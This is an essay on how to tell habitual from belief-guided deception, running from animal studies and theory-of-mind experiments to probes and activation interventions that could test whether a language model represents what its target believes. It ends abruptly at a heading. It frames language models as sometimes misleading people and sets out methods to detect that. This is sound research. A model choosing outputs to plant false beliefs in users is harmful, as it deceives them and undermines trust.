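# Representing the target's beliefs as the test of how deceptive a neural network is

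## Levels of deception in animals, and how a network's internal states are read

In the study of animal behaviour, deception occurs when one organism benefits because another responds to something false. This definition covers both a harmless butterfly with the colours of a foul-tasting one and a planned lie. Researchers therefore sort deception into levels, reserving the highest for deceivers that take account of what their target (the agent they mislead) believes. The question of which level applies now arises for artificial neural networks, especially large language models, the systems that write the text in chatbots, because some of what they write misleads people.

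Two systems can each make a visitor leave by saying that an occupied room is empty, but do so for different reasons. One says it because that sentence has got rid of visitors before. The other has an internal record of what the visitor thinks is in the room, and chooses the sentence for the false belief it will cause. Their behaviour looks the same to the visitor, but the best-known scale of animal deception puts them at different levels. Researchers studying animals had to rely mostly on behaviour to tell such cases apart, whereas in a network a researcher can record and alter every number the system computes in producing the sentence.

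### Mitchell's definition and his four levels

The psychologist Robert Mitchell published the scale in 1986, in a chapter called *A Framework for Discussing Deception*. The scale rests on a definition of deception that involves a sender S and a receiver R, the target. *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) gives the definition as follows: R registers something Y from S, and S benefits when R acts appropriately toward Y because Y means X, although X is untrue.

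A blue jay that has become sick from eating an unpalatable butterfly will avoid a palatable species that looks the same. Here the jay is R, the palatable butterfly is S, the wing pattern is Y, and X is something like "this will make you ill". The jay responds sensibly to what the pattern usually means, and the butterfly survives. When two unpalatable species share a pattern (Müllerian mimicry), X is true of both, so the jay is not deceived. Mitchell calls it self-deception when S and R are the same organism.

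The definition sets no conditions on what goes on inside S, so Šekrst can apply it to plants, fungi and bacteria. For the same reason, the levels are needed to distinguish the butterfly from the liar.

A level-one deceiver acts or looks the same way all its life. *Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) gives the rule as "always do p" or "always look like p". A mimicking butterfly fits this rule because it cannot change its pattern, whatever a jay does. Jays influence the pattern only over many generations, because better mimics leave more offspring.

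Level two adds a condition. The rule becomes "do p given that q is the case", where p is something the deceiver does and q is something the target does. An anglerfish has a worm-like lure between its eyes and moves it only when prey is present. It does not learn to do this, and once the trigger is there the act follows. (The lure itself, which the fish carries whether or not anything is near, would by the same reasoning sit at level one. Šekrst allows that predatory mimicry of this sort is a borderline case.)

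At level three, the deceiver learns to do what, in Mitchell's phrase, "has resulted in some desired consequence q in our past". One of his examples is a dog that learns to limp around people because it gets more petting when its foot seems hurt. Learning by trial and error takes time, so a trick that takes an animal months to develop may belong to this level. The dog may well limp on purpose, because it believes that limping brings petting. Mitchell would call that intentional but not intentionally deceptive, since the dog need not have any belief about what people think is wrong with its foot. Courtland remarks that the target is only an object to a deceiver like this, though a complicated one that moves and does things.

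At level four, the deceiver has a program that can reprogram itself in response to the target's past and present actions, and the deceiver plans the deception before it acts. Mitchell adds that its actions appear "intelligible only if the animal is described as having planned the deception". This is an odd condition for a definition because it depends on how an observer describes the animal, and an observer may infer planning only because they don't know the animal's history. Courtland more directly requires that the deceiver represent the target as having mental states and intend to give it a false belief. Most people would agree that humans do this, but it is an open question whether any other animal does.

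Accounts of Mitchell's scale disagree about the broken-wing display, in which a bird leads a predator away from the nest by fluttering along the ground with a wing spread and dragging. Many birds do this, and Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes the act as most realistic in shorebirds, waterfowl and other ground-nesters. Popular summaries of the scale give it as an example of level three. Šekrst discusses it under level two, and notes that Mitchell himself calls it "injury-feigning" on page 24 of his chapter. He states the rule for level two on that same page and the rule for level three on page 25, so he seems to have placed the display at level two, below the limping dog. The biology supports this. Léna de Framond, an ornithologist at the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology who led a study of the display, says in Audubon's *Injury or Illusion* that birds perform it instinctively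 and do not learn it. According to The Scientist, the display occurs in families from pheasants and ducks to songbirds, and their spread across the evolutionary tree suggests that it evolved several times, driven by predation.

That ranking may seem unfair to the bird, but a scale that mixes two criteria will sometimes give surprising results. Level three is defined by how the deceiver acquired its behaviour, and level four by what happens inside it when it acts.

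Mitchell revised the scale in 1993 to have six levels, including one just below intentional deception for animals that can pretend and plan in imagination. He argued that an animal should show evidence of pretending before anyone credits it with intending to deceive. Courtland accepts that pretence is necessary but includes it in a broad level three, and both he and Šekrst keep the four levels from 1986.

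### Beliefs about beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the vocabulary that later writers use to say what level four adds. He calls something an intentional system if we can usefully ascribe beliefs and desires to it, and he sorts these systems by what the beliefs and desires are about. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world, but none about beliefs or desires. A second-order system also has beliefs, desires and other mental states about beliefs and desires, either its own or someone else's. For example, x wants y to believe that x is hungry. In a third-order case, x wants y to believe that x believes he is alone. The order is the number of mental verbs nested inside one another, and it can go higher than three.

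Level four needs the second order because a false belief is one of the steps in the plan. The limping dog's plan, if it has one, is to limp so that its owner pets it. A dog at level four would limp so that its owner believes its foot hurts and therefore pets it. To choose the limp for that reason, the dog needs a desire or a belief about what the owner believes. It does not need the third order, because its plan need not involve the owner's thoughts about the dog's thoughts.

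Level four requires a second-order state about the target's beliefs in particular, and that state must play a part in the choice of the act. Šekrst classes a subordinate monkey's belief that a dominant one wants his food as first-order, but by Dennett's definition it is second-order, since it is a belief about a desire. The monkey could hide his food because of this belief without any idea of where the dominant monkey thinks the food is.

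A case from the Swiss zoologist Heini Hediger shows why this is difficult to apply. In 1955 he described a captive gorilla that lured her keeper to the cage by acting as if her arm were stuck. Mitchell put her at level three. Šekrst leans toward the same level but thinks level four is feasible too. On the cautious reading, the gorilla repeated a trick that she remembered had worked before. On the generous reading, she was trying to make the keeper believe that she was in trouble. Hediger's description fits both readings, so it does not settle which is right. If the keeper had just watched her pull the arm free, a gorilla who acts on what the keeper believes ought to drop the trick, while one who repeats what has worked might well carry on.

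Mitchell's example of level four is two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock. They belonged to a group of nine that the psychologist E. W. Menzel studied for six years and observed together in a one-acre field cage, where he hid food. Rock, the dominant animal, would race over and take all the food as soon as Belle uncovered it, and Belle became slower and slower to approach it. Mitchell interprets their exchanges as a series of deceptions by which they avoided giving away where the food was.

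Menzel himself was more guarded. He returned to the study in a comment published alongside Whiten and Byrne (1988), *Tactical deception in primates*, a survey of reported cases. Without naming the animals, he described a chimpanzee that takes a roundabout path to hidden food when a companion that usually takes everything is there, but goes straight to it when the only companion is one that begs for a small share. This is better evidence than a single striking episode because only the company differs. It shows that the route depends on who is watching, but leaves open whether it depends on what the watcher believes, and Menzel did not claim that it did. He wrote that his problem had been one of "(zoological) geometry or mechanics", and he thought "deception" was as accurate a word as any for the pattern of movement. Belle would also hang back if she had merely learned that digging in front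 of Rock loses the food. Researchers long disputed whether any record of behaviour could rule out this kind of explanation.

Whiten and Byrne clarified the dispute by asking what a deceiver's brain must represent. By a representation they meant "simply a neurally coded counterpart of some aspect of the world". Under that definition, the claim about Belle is that something in her brain varied with what Rock believed and guided her behavior. Nobody in that field cage could look inside her brain to check. In an artificial network, any such counterpart would be a pattern in a list of numbers that a researcher can save to a file.

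### Reading and changing the inside of a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums (a common one turns every negative number into zero). The output of one layer is the input of the next. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

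The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model processes a passage, and the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was p, the loss, which measures the error, is −ln p. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The program then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

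θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for the size of the step. The method is called gradient descent, and training repeats the step an enormous number of times. Developers usually go on to train the model with examples of good answers and with scores for its own answers, again by adjusting weights along a gradient.

In ordinary training, developers specify what counts as a good output but not how the network should produce it. They do not build in a representation of what the reader believes, or of a statement being false. A network may learn such representations because they help to lower the loss, or it may do without them. As with the gorilla, we cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

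A network's weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input, differ with every input. For each token, each layer of a large language model produces a list of several thousand activations, written h.

The usual way to find out whether h carries some piece of information is to train a probe. A probe is a very simple classifier that takes h and returns a number between 0 and 1:

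probe output = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by the corresponding number in w, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. To detect falsity, for example, a researcher runs many statements, each labeled true or false, through the network. She stores h for each statement and fits w and b so that the output is near 1 for false statements and near 0 for true ones. The network's own weights do not change.

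Suppose a probe reads only two activations, and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If "Paris is in Spain" produces h = (2.0, 0.5), then w·h + b = 4.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is 0.92, so the probe classes the statement as false. If "Paris is in France" produces h = (0.5, 1.5), then w·h + b = 1.0 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is 0.18, so the probe classes it as true. Geometrically, a straight line divides the plane of possible activations, with statements classed as false on one side and those classed as true on the other.

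Researchers test a probe on statements that they did not use to fit it. Even a good score on these can mislead. If most of the false statements contained the word "not", the probe may have learned to detect "not" instead of falsity, so the researcher also has to test it on true statements that contain "not" and false ones that don't. A probe should also be simple, because a powerful classifier might itself determine whether Paris is in Spain, and its success would then reveal little about the network under study. A probe that can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs has much less capacity to do that.

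To go further, the researcher can intervene by stopping the calculation at some layer, changing h, and running the later layers on the changed values. In the example, adding 0.8 times w to the activations for "Paris is in France" moves them from (0.5, 1.5) to (2.1, 0.7). The probe's output rises from 0.18 to 0.92, the same as for the false statement. This rise follows from the arithmetic alone, so the researcher has to check the network's own output. If the network's answer to whether the statement is true changes from yes to no, and this happens across many statements, then the direction w affects what the network does. The researcher can compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, because a large enough change to the activations will make almost any network produce nonsense.

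Researchers can also remove information by subtracting from each h its component along w. This makes w·h zero, so this probe returns σ(−1), or about 0.27, for every statement. They can also copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another and check which parts of the first run's answer appear in the second.

A probe can show that a network contains some information, while an intervention can show whether the network uses it. Suppose a toy version of the system at the door has two activations. The first is 1 when a visitor is at the door, the second is 1 when the visitor believes that somebody is in the room, and each is 0 otherwise. The system says "the room is empty" when its score, 3 times the first activation plus 0 times the second, is above 2. A probe for the visitor's belief would be right every time, because the second activation tracks that belief perfectly. But if a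 researcher changes the second activation from 1 to 0 with the visitor still at the door, the score stays at 3 and the system says the same thing. If she changes the first from 1 to 0 instead, the score falls to 0 and the system no longer says the room is empty. The system represents the visitor's belief but doesn't use it, so its deception is at the same level as the anglerfish's.

In a real network, weights are seldom exactly zero and the same information tends to be stored in several places, so both kinds of result are harder to interpret. An intervention may leave the answer unchanged because it altered only one copy of the information and a later layer recomputed it from the text. It may also change the answer by altering something correlated with the belief instead of the belief itself. For example, if visitors in the test stories believe somebody is in the room only when they have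 seen a person go in, a direction fitted to the belief may actually represent what the visitor saw, and changing it will alter the answer in either case. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs stories in which the visitor saw nobody go in but was told that somebody was there.

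## Why behaviour could not settle what animal deceivers know

For some forty years, researchers tried to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal deceiver responds to what its target has seen or to what the target believes. Their experiments got much better, but the researchers never agreed on what the results meant.

Most of the dispute concerned "theory of mind", the ability to ascribe mental states such as seeing, wanting and believing to others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. A deceiver at Mitchell's fourth level must have it, so Courtland counts evidence of such deception as evidence of a theory of mind. But an animal might have a theory of mind and never use it to mislead its companions.

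### The logical problem

Suppose a chimpanzee sees a keeper put a banana under a bucket while a stronger rival looks on, and then keeps away from the bucket. It is natural to say that the chimpanzee thinks the rival believes there is a banana there. The argument against drawing this conclusion goes as follows:

1. A chimpanzee cannot perceive a rival's belief. If it ascribes one, it must go by something it can perceive, such as the rival having faced the bucket while the keeper hid the banana.
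2. The ascribed belief is useful only because it leads from this cue to a prediction, namely that the rival will go to the bucket.
3. A rule that leads straight from the cue to the prediction ("a rival that faced the food when it disappeared will go there") is just as useful, and contains nothing about beliefs.
4. Experimenters can change the cues and record what the chimpanzee does. Since both explanations connect the same cues with the same behaviour, any result that fits one will fit the other.

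Accounts like the one in step 3 are behaviour-rule explanations, in which the animal follows a rule about what others see or do without representing what they believe. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls the difficulty of ruling them out the logical problem. More trials and tighter controls don't remove it, because it comes from the form of the experiments.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, in *Chimpanzee minds*, think that human habit makes the belief explanation look stronger than it is. People ascribe thoughts to other beings and take certain behaviour as a sign that those beings ascribe thoughts to one another, so most researchers are comfortable assuming from the start that chimpanzees do. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, set a stricter standard. An animal has a theory of mind only if it predicts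 what others will do by positing unobservable inner states that belong to each individual's own point of view and affect that individual's behaviour. To meet this standard, an experiment has to find something the animal could do by positing such a state but not from observable cues alone.

The argument works equally well against people. A child who says where Tom will look for his toy has also relied on what Tom saw and did. Courtland accepts this double standard, arguing that we have other evidence about humans, including introspection. That seems right, but then the logical problem has its full force only where behaviour is the only evidence. The argument also doesn't show that any animal actually follows the proposed rule. A critic who writes the rule after seeing the result can always make it fit, so we should also ask how the animal could have acquired the rule and whether the same rule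 covers the next experiment.

### From anecdotes to experiments

Whiten and Byrne began their survey by writing to many primatologists to ask for anything they had seen that implied tactical deception. They then sorted the replies by the kind of thinking each case seemed to involve. Irwin Bernstein, in a comment Courtland quotes, objected that "the plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'". Byrne answered that the reports came from experienced rather than casual observers, and that deception in the wild is too rare and spontaneous to study easily in an experiment.

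Byrne may be right about the observers, but even an accurate anecdote leaves out the animal's history. Dennett discusses a dog that whimpered in vain for the chair her master was sitting in. She then scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may have wanted him to believe that she needed to go out, or she may only have learned that scratching gets him to the door. A single instance might be a coincidence, and a dog that does it every week has had plenty of chances to learn that it works. Courtland concludes that the frequency of a behaviour cannot settle the question, and that good evidence of level four requires the animal to reach the same end in varied ways. Dennett suggested that the dog could also try to get the chair by running to the window, looking out and growling.

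Woodruff and Premack had already tried to produce deception under controlled conditions in 1979. Four young chimpanzees could see which container held food but couldn't reach it, and depended on a human trainer who didn't know where it was. A cooperative trainer who found the food gave it to the chimpanzee, while a competitive one kept it. The chimpanzees showed the cooperative trainer the right location from the start. They also learned to withhold cues from the competitive trainer or mislead him, but only after long training. This is deception by Mitchell's definition. But a chimpanzee that has lost its food dozens of times by showing the competitive trainer the right container has good reason to stop, whatever it thinks he believes, and the slow learning points to level three.

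Brandon Wheeler's experiments with tufted capuchin monkeys have the same limitation. He put bananas on feeding platforms and recorded the alarm calls that capuchins normally give when they see a predator. Subordinate monkeys made nearly all the calls that could count as false, many of them while on or within two metres of a platform. The dominant monkeys fled and the callers stayed to eat. A caller could be trying to make the others believe that a predator is near, or it could have noticed only that calling empties the platform.

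Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello made more progress by studying competition, in effect running a controlled version of Belle and Rock. They placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a space containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinate much preferred the hidden piece. This preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so the subordinate was not simply drawn to food beside a barrier. According to *Vicarious representation*, a general account of social cognition, other researchers disputed the finding, but later work replicated it with adequate controls.

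In a follow-up experiment, the subordinate watched a person hide the food, and the experimenters varied whether the dominant watched too. Subordinates went for the food more readily when the dominant had not seen it being hidden, even though the dominant was in the same position at the moment of choice in both cases, so they needed some record of what had happened earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello also studied concealment directly in 2006, with eight chimpanzees that competed against a human for food. From their first trials, the chimpanzees chose to approach by routes hidden from the human's view, sometimes roundabout ones. Trial-and-error learning within the experiment can't explain this behaviour, though it can explain that of Woodruff and Premack's animals. A defender of behaviour rules has to say that the chimpanzees already had the rule before the experiment, which is plausible enough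 for animals that have always lived with dominant companions.

None of these experiments required the chimpanzees to understand a false belief. The subordinate only needed to know whether the dominant had seen the food, and to expect no competition for food it hadn't seen. In a passage that *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes, Call and Tomasello answer Premack and Woodruff's question with "a definite yes" if theory of mind is broadly construed, but say the answer might be no if it means understanding false beliefs.

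### Where the apes looked

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues cast doubt on that answer with a false-belief test on great apes. Their method, borrowed from research on infants too young to talk, measures where the subject looks in anticipation of what someone is about to do (Bugnyar, 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*).

The apes watched films in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure left. When he came back to search, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure. They could not have been looking at where the figure really was, since it was in neither haystack. In a second experiment, with an object hidden in a box, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man had last seen the object. Random looking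 would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty, so the second result is stronger evidence that the apes were not looking at random.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the movements and colours in the films might have directed the apes' gaze without the apes thinking about the man. Krupenye's team made a version with moving shapes in place of people. The apes looked ahead much less often, and showed no significant tendency to pick the correct side. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but it is harder to rule out that the apes were following a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. An ape that follows this rule will look at the correct haystack every time without representing what the man believes.

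Anticipatory-looking tests of false belief also have a poor record in humans. Several laboratories have repeated them with children and adults, and many found weak effects or none. Apes may do better than humans because Krupenye's films were designed to be exciting, while many of the older films are dull. But few apes are available for eye-tracking, and overlapping groups of researchers produced the two best-known positive results, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact proportions.

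### Goggles, barriers and peepholes

Heyes had proposed a test in 1998 that could decide between the two explanations. An animal wears two pairs of goggles that differ in colour, and finds that it can see through only one of them. Nobody else can tell from the outside which pair is opaque. The animal then meets two people, one in each pair, and has to choose between them, for example when begging for food. It has never seen how anyone behaves in either pair, so it can't have learned a rule such as "people in red goggles don't respond". To choose correctly, it has to apply its own experience of not seeing to somebody else.

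Chimpanzees that had grown up in close contact with humans failed a test of this type, with visors. Much later, Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate an agent’s action in a false-belief test*, combined the idea with anticipatory looking. They gave some apes experience with an opaque barrier and others with one that looked similar from a distance but was see-through up close. All of the apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind such a barrier while someone moved the object he wanted. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look where the actor had last seen the object. Both groups saw the same film, so nothing on the screen can account for the difference.

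Results from other species are mixed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result. Ravens did better in a study by Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner, which *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (Emery and Clayton, 2016) calls exciting. The ravens first looked through a peephole at someone hiding food. Later they hid their own food next to a wall while recorded raven sounds came from the other side. If the peephole was open, they guarded their food as they do when another raven is watching. They could see no other raven, so a rule about another bird's eyes, head or posture could not explain their behaviour.

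Lurz's reply applies to all of these results. An animal can track a line of gaze, an unobstructed straight path from another animal's eyes to an object, without any idea that anyone sees anything. An ape that has been behind an opaque barrier learns that the barrier blocks such lines, as a wall does, and can then apply whatever rule it already had for walls. This also fits the ravens' behaviour, because the peephole is a gap in a wall.

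An animal can also get the right answer without ascribing any belief. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, about a zoo chimpanzee that concealed stones before throwing them at visitors, points out that an animal might reason about what it would have done in the other's place while assuming nothing about the other's state of mind. Emery and Clayton similarly distinguish between simulating another mind and having a theory about it. An ape that remembers the opaque barrier and imagines itself behind it may correctly expect the actor to search in the wrong place. Whether this amounts to representing the actor's belief depends on what we require of a representation.

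The goggles test excludes rules that an animal could learn by watching others in goggles, but not broader rules. The rules also get more abstract with each experiment. A line of gaze from an unseen raven through an open peephole is hardly more observable than a belief, and at some point the competing explanations may differ in little more than name. Lurz prefers tests in which an object looks different from what it is, so that two rival animals with equally clear lines of gaze to it would still take it for different things.

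### Causing a belief in order to cause an act

Courtland tries to say what all these tests should be looking for. He starts with an analysis of causal knowledge by the philosopher Radu Bogdan. A rat that presses a lever for food has learned a movement that ends in eating, but it may treat the lever as an extension of its paw. It needs no idea that the lever does anything to the food. Bogdan reserves causal knowledge for an agent that represents a further step, in which the thing it acts on brings about the result. Applied to deception, this gives the following form, with brackets around what the deceiver represents:

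act → [mental state X in the target → desired outcome]

A deceiver with this structure produces X because it represents X as the cause of what it wants. Courtland contrasts this structure with a lesser form in which the brackets contain only an autonomous agent and the outcome. A deceiver of the lesser form knows that the target pursues goals and moves under its own power, but not that the target represents the world. Courtland leaves this deceiver at level three, however clever its trick is.

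He takes two conditions from Bogdan for inferring from behaviour that an animal has reached the higher form. Generality means that the animal uses the same mental state for different purposes and in different contexts. Separability means that it can bring about the state in different ways. Tomasello and Call imagine a monkey that stronger animals keep away from a watering hole. One day it sees a rock roll down the cliff and scare them off. If it later pushes a rock down, it may just have noticed that falling rocks scatter monkeys. If it also makes a strange noise behind the cliff, it seems to have grasped that fear makes them leave, which satisfies separability. It would satisfy generality if it also frightened others to protect food or to escape an attacker.

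The reasoning behind this proposal is that one internal state can replace many separate rules. Suppose the monkey knows three ways to cause fear and four uses for it. With a separate rule for each combination, it would need 3 × 4 = 12 rules. With one internal state, it needs three links leading into the state and four leading out, or seven in all. Each new way to cause fear requires four more rules but only one more link. Variety therefore makes an explanation by separate rules less attractive, though never impossible. Courtland himself says that the two conditions only help us find out whether an animal deceives at level four. An animal could do so without ever displaying either of them.

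A sceptic can accept that there is an intermediate state and still deny that it represents anything mental. The monkey may have a category for "startled" animals, which it recognizes by their posture and expects to run. Fear also has visible signs, which makes it an easier case than belief. The equivalent for a false belief would be an animal that could use several unrelated means to make a rival believe that food was in the wrong place, and that exploited this belief for several unrelated ends. Even then, we would be inferring the intermediate state from what the animal perceives and does.

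### Neurons that track what others believe

Menzel, Woodruff and Premack, and Hare and his colleagues had only behaviour to go on. Researchers can now look further in at least one primate, humans. By the early 2000s, brain-imaging studies of people had linked several regions to thinking about others' beliefs, but imaging averages over huge numbers of cells and reveals little about what any of them represent. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded from individual neurons.

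The researchers' main experiment had 11 participants, who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for conditions such as tremor and Parkinson's disease. While surgeons advanced the electrodes, the researchers recorded 212 neurons in the upper part of the frontal lobe and played the patients short stories. In one false-belief story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The patient then had to say where Tom thinks the jar is. In the matching true-belief story, you open the jar after Tom leaves but don't move it. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the neurons' firing, as one would fit a probe to a network's activations, and tested whether it could identify which kind of story the patient was thinking about.

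For 49 of the 212 neurons (23%), it could tell a false belief from a true one better than chance. With those neurons taken together it was right 78% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Jamali and colleagues then ruled out several simpler explanations:

| What the neurons might be tracking instead | How the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch between past and present | Used the classifier on stories about physical records, such as an out-of-date photograph | 50%, no better than chance |
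| The jar moving after Tom leaves | Let Tom watch the move through a window, so that his belief is true | 77%, about as good as before |
| False beliefs in general, including one's own | Used the classifier on stories about the patient's own imagined beliefs, with four other patients | 49%, no better than chance |

The neurons also carried some information about the subject of the belief, such as a container, a food or an animal (64% accuracy, against 50% for guessing). The classifier distinguished false beliefs from true ones on 72% of the trials that patients answered correctly, but on only 56% of those they got wrong.

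This is far more than any behavioural experiment on apes has provided. It comes close to what Courtland's analysis requires, a state that varies with another person's belief across stories that have little else in common. But in stories like these, Tom's belief follows from what he saw, so neurons that tracked only what he saw would give much the same results. The researchers also later reconstructed the electrode positions and found that the electrodes were further back and to the side than first reported, near or outside the areas that imaging studies associate with theory of mind. Most importantly, Jamali and colleagues recorded the neurons' activity but did not change it. The drop on wrong answers suggests that the patients used this activity to reach their answers, but a correlation cannot prove it.

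Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others’ False-Belief-Driven Actions*, made the kind of change that the human study lacked by silencing neurons. Macaques watching films in which an object changes place tended to look toward where an actor with a false belief was about to go. The researchers used a virus to give neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, an artificial receptor, then injected a drug that acted on the receptor to quieten those neurons. This gaze bias disappeared, although the monkeys could still follow objects that they saw or remembered. The drug had no such effect on monkeys without the receptor, so the drug alone wasn't responsible.

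The experiment shows that the looking bias depends on this region, but not what the neurons there represent. In *A causal role for frontal cortico-cortical coordination in social action monitoring*, Ninomiya, Noritake and colleagues (2020) found that the medial prefrontal cortex of macaques also monitors the actions of others, using signals from another frontal area. A monkey following the rule "others go back to where they last saw things" would also need to track others' actions, so silencing the region might disrupt its use of the rule as easily as it would a representation of belief. Hayashi and colleagues are careful to write of "false-belief attribution-like behaviors".

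Neither study both read the content of neural activity and changed that activity. The study of patients did only the first, and the study of macaques did only the second. Nor did either study involve deception. The patients answered questions about Tom, whom they had no reason to mislead, and the macaques could gain nothing from the mistake of the actor they watched on a screen. A person could have every neuron that Jamali and colleagues describe and still lie from habit. To place a deceiver at level four on neural evidence, researchers would have to find such activity while the deceiver was choosing what to do, and then show that altering the activity altered the choice.

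## What it means to require a representation of the target's beliefs

Before looking for such activity in a deceiver, a researcher needs to know which representations to look for and what they have to do. Courtland's diagram gives a general answer, in which a deceiver acts to produce a mental state that it represents as the cause of what it wants. The target-belief criterion makes this answer more specific.

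Let p be the falsehood that the target is to believe. A deceiver meets the criterion when all of the following hold:

1. Falsity: it represents p as false.
2. Current belief: it represents what the target now believes about p, which may be nothing either way.
3. Effect: it represents how its output would change that belief or keep it up.
4. Selection: it produces the output because of this effect.

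The word "because" has a testable meaning here, namely that the deceiver would have been less likely to produce that output if it had represented the effect differently and nothing else had changed. To represent something, in Whiten and Byrne's modest sense, is to have an internal counterpart of something in the world. Whether such a counterpart counts as a belief is a separate dispute. The conditions concern only the deceiver. If the target sees through the trick, no deception has taken place, but the same process may have occurred inside the would-be deceiver.

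Suppose a used car has a cracked engine block, so p, "this car is sound", is false. One clerk knows about the crack but reads "all our cars are sound" off a card to every customer, without considering what they believe. He meets only the falsity condition. A second clerk also knows that the customer believes the car is sound, but he says "it's fine" only to get back to his lunch. He represents her current belief but hasn't considered how his words will affect it. A third clerk foresees that denying the crack will keep the customer fooled, but he denies it only because his manager fires anyone who departs from the card. Of the four conditions, he fails only selection, since he would say the same thing to a mechanic who had just found the crack.

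A listener can also come to believe something other than what a statement says. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) retells a joke about this. On a train from Moscow, Pavel tells Trofim, truthfully, that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel only said Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. A slightly less suspicious listener would have concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, and a trusting one would have believed him and learned the truth. To deceive Trofim with that sentence, Pavel has to represent how Trofim will interpret it.

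If we drop the falsity condition, the other three describe honest persuasion. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray knows that the patient thinks his arm isn't broken, expects the X-ray to change his mind, and shows it to him for that reason.

### A seller and two kinds of buyer

Suppose a seller gains 10 if the buyer ends up believing the car is sound. He loses 3 if he denies the crack to a buyer who knows about it, because she will warn her friends. An unaware buyer believes the car is sound with probability 0.9 after a denial and 0.1 after an admission (a few buyers don't listen). A buyer who knows about the crack never believes the car is sound.

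With an unaware buyer, a denial is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 to the seller and an admission is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. With an informed buyer, a denial is worth −3 and an admission is worth 0. A belief-guided seller works out what each buyer believes and how his answer will affect that belief, so he denies the crack to the unaware buyer and admits it to the informed one. A seller who denies the crack out of fixed habit does so with both buyers.

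The habit costs the seller little when few buyers are informed. If one buyer in ten knows about the crack, the belief-guided seller makes an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 per buyer, and the habitual seller makes 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.8. A process that rewards sellers for profit alone would therefore tend only weakly to replace the habit with a strategy guided by buyers' beliefs.

A third seller follows the rule "deny if the buyer has not seen the inspection report". As long as informed buyers have all learned of the crack from the report, he does exactly what the belief-guided seller does. To separate the two, we need a buyer whose belief doesn't match what she has seen:

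| Buyer | Worth of denying | Worth of admitting | Belief-guided seller | Habitual seller | Report-rule seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the report, unaware | 9 | 1 | denies | denies | denies |
| Has read the report, knows | −3 | 0 | admits | denies | admits |
| Has not seen the report, but a friend told her | −3 | 0 | admits | denies | denies |
| Has seen the report, in a language she can't read | 9 | 1 | denies | denies | admits |

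The last two rows separate them. But a defender of the behaviour-rule explanation can change the rule to "deny if the buyer has neither read about the crack nor heard about it", which is the logical problem again.

The test is stricter when the seller is unsure whether the buyer knows about the crack. If he thinks she knows with probability q, a denial is worth 9(1 − q) − 3q and an admission is worth 1 − q. Denying is better when 8 > 11q, so the belief-guided seller should keep denying until he is about 73% sure that she knows. If the loss from a bad denial rises from 3 to 30, he should switch to admitting at 8/38, or about 21%. There is no reason to expect a seller who follows a rule about reports to switch at either point.

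Changing what the seller wants tests the selection condition more directly. Suppose his brother hopes to buy the car, so the seller loses 10 if the customer believes it is sound. With an unaware customer, a denial is then worth −9 and an admission −1. A seller who chooses his words for their effect on her belief will therefore start admitting the crack, while the other two sellers will answer as before.

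If the seller is a neural network, changing the internal state that represents the buyer's knowledge should make a belief-guided seller admit what it had denied, but should leave a report-rule seller's answer unchanged.

### What other definitions require

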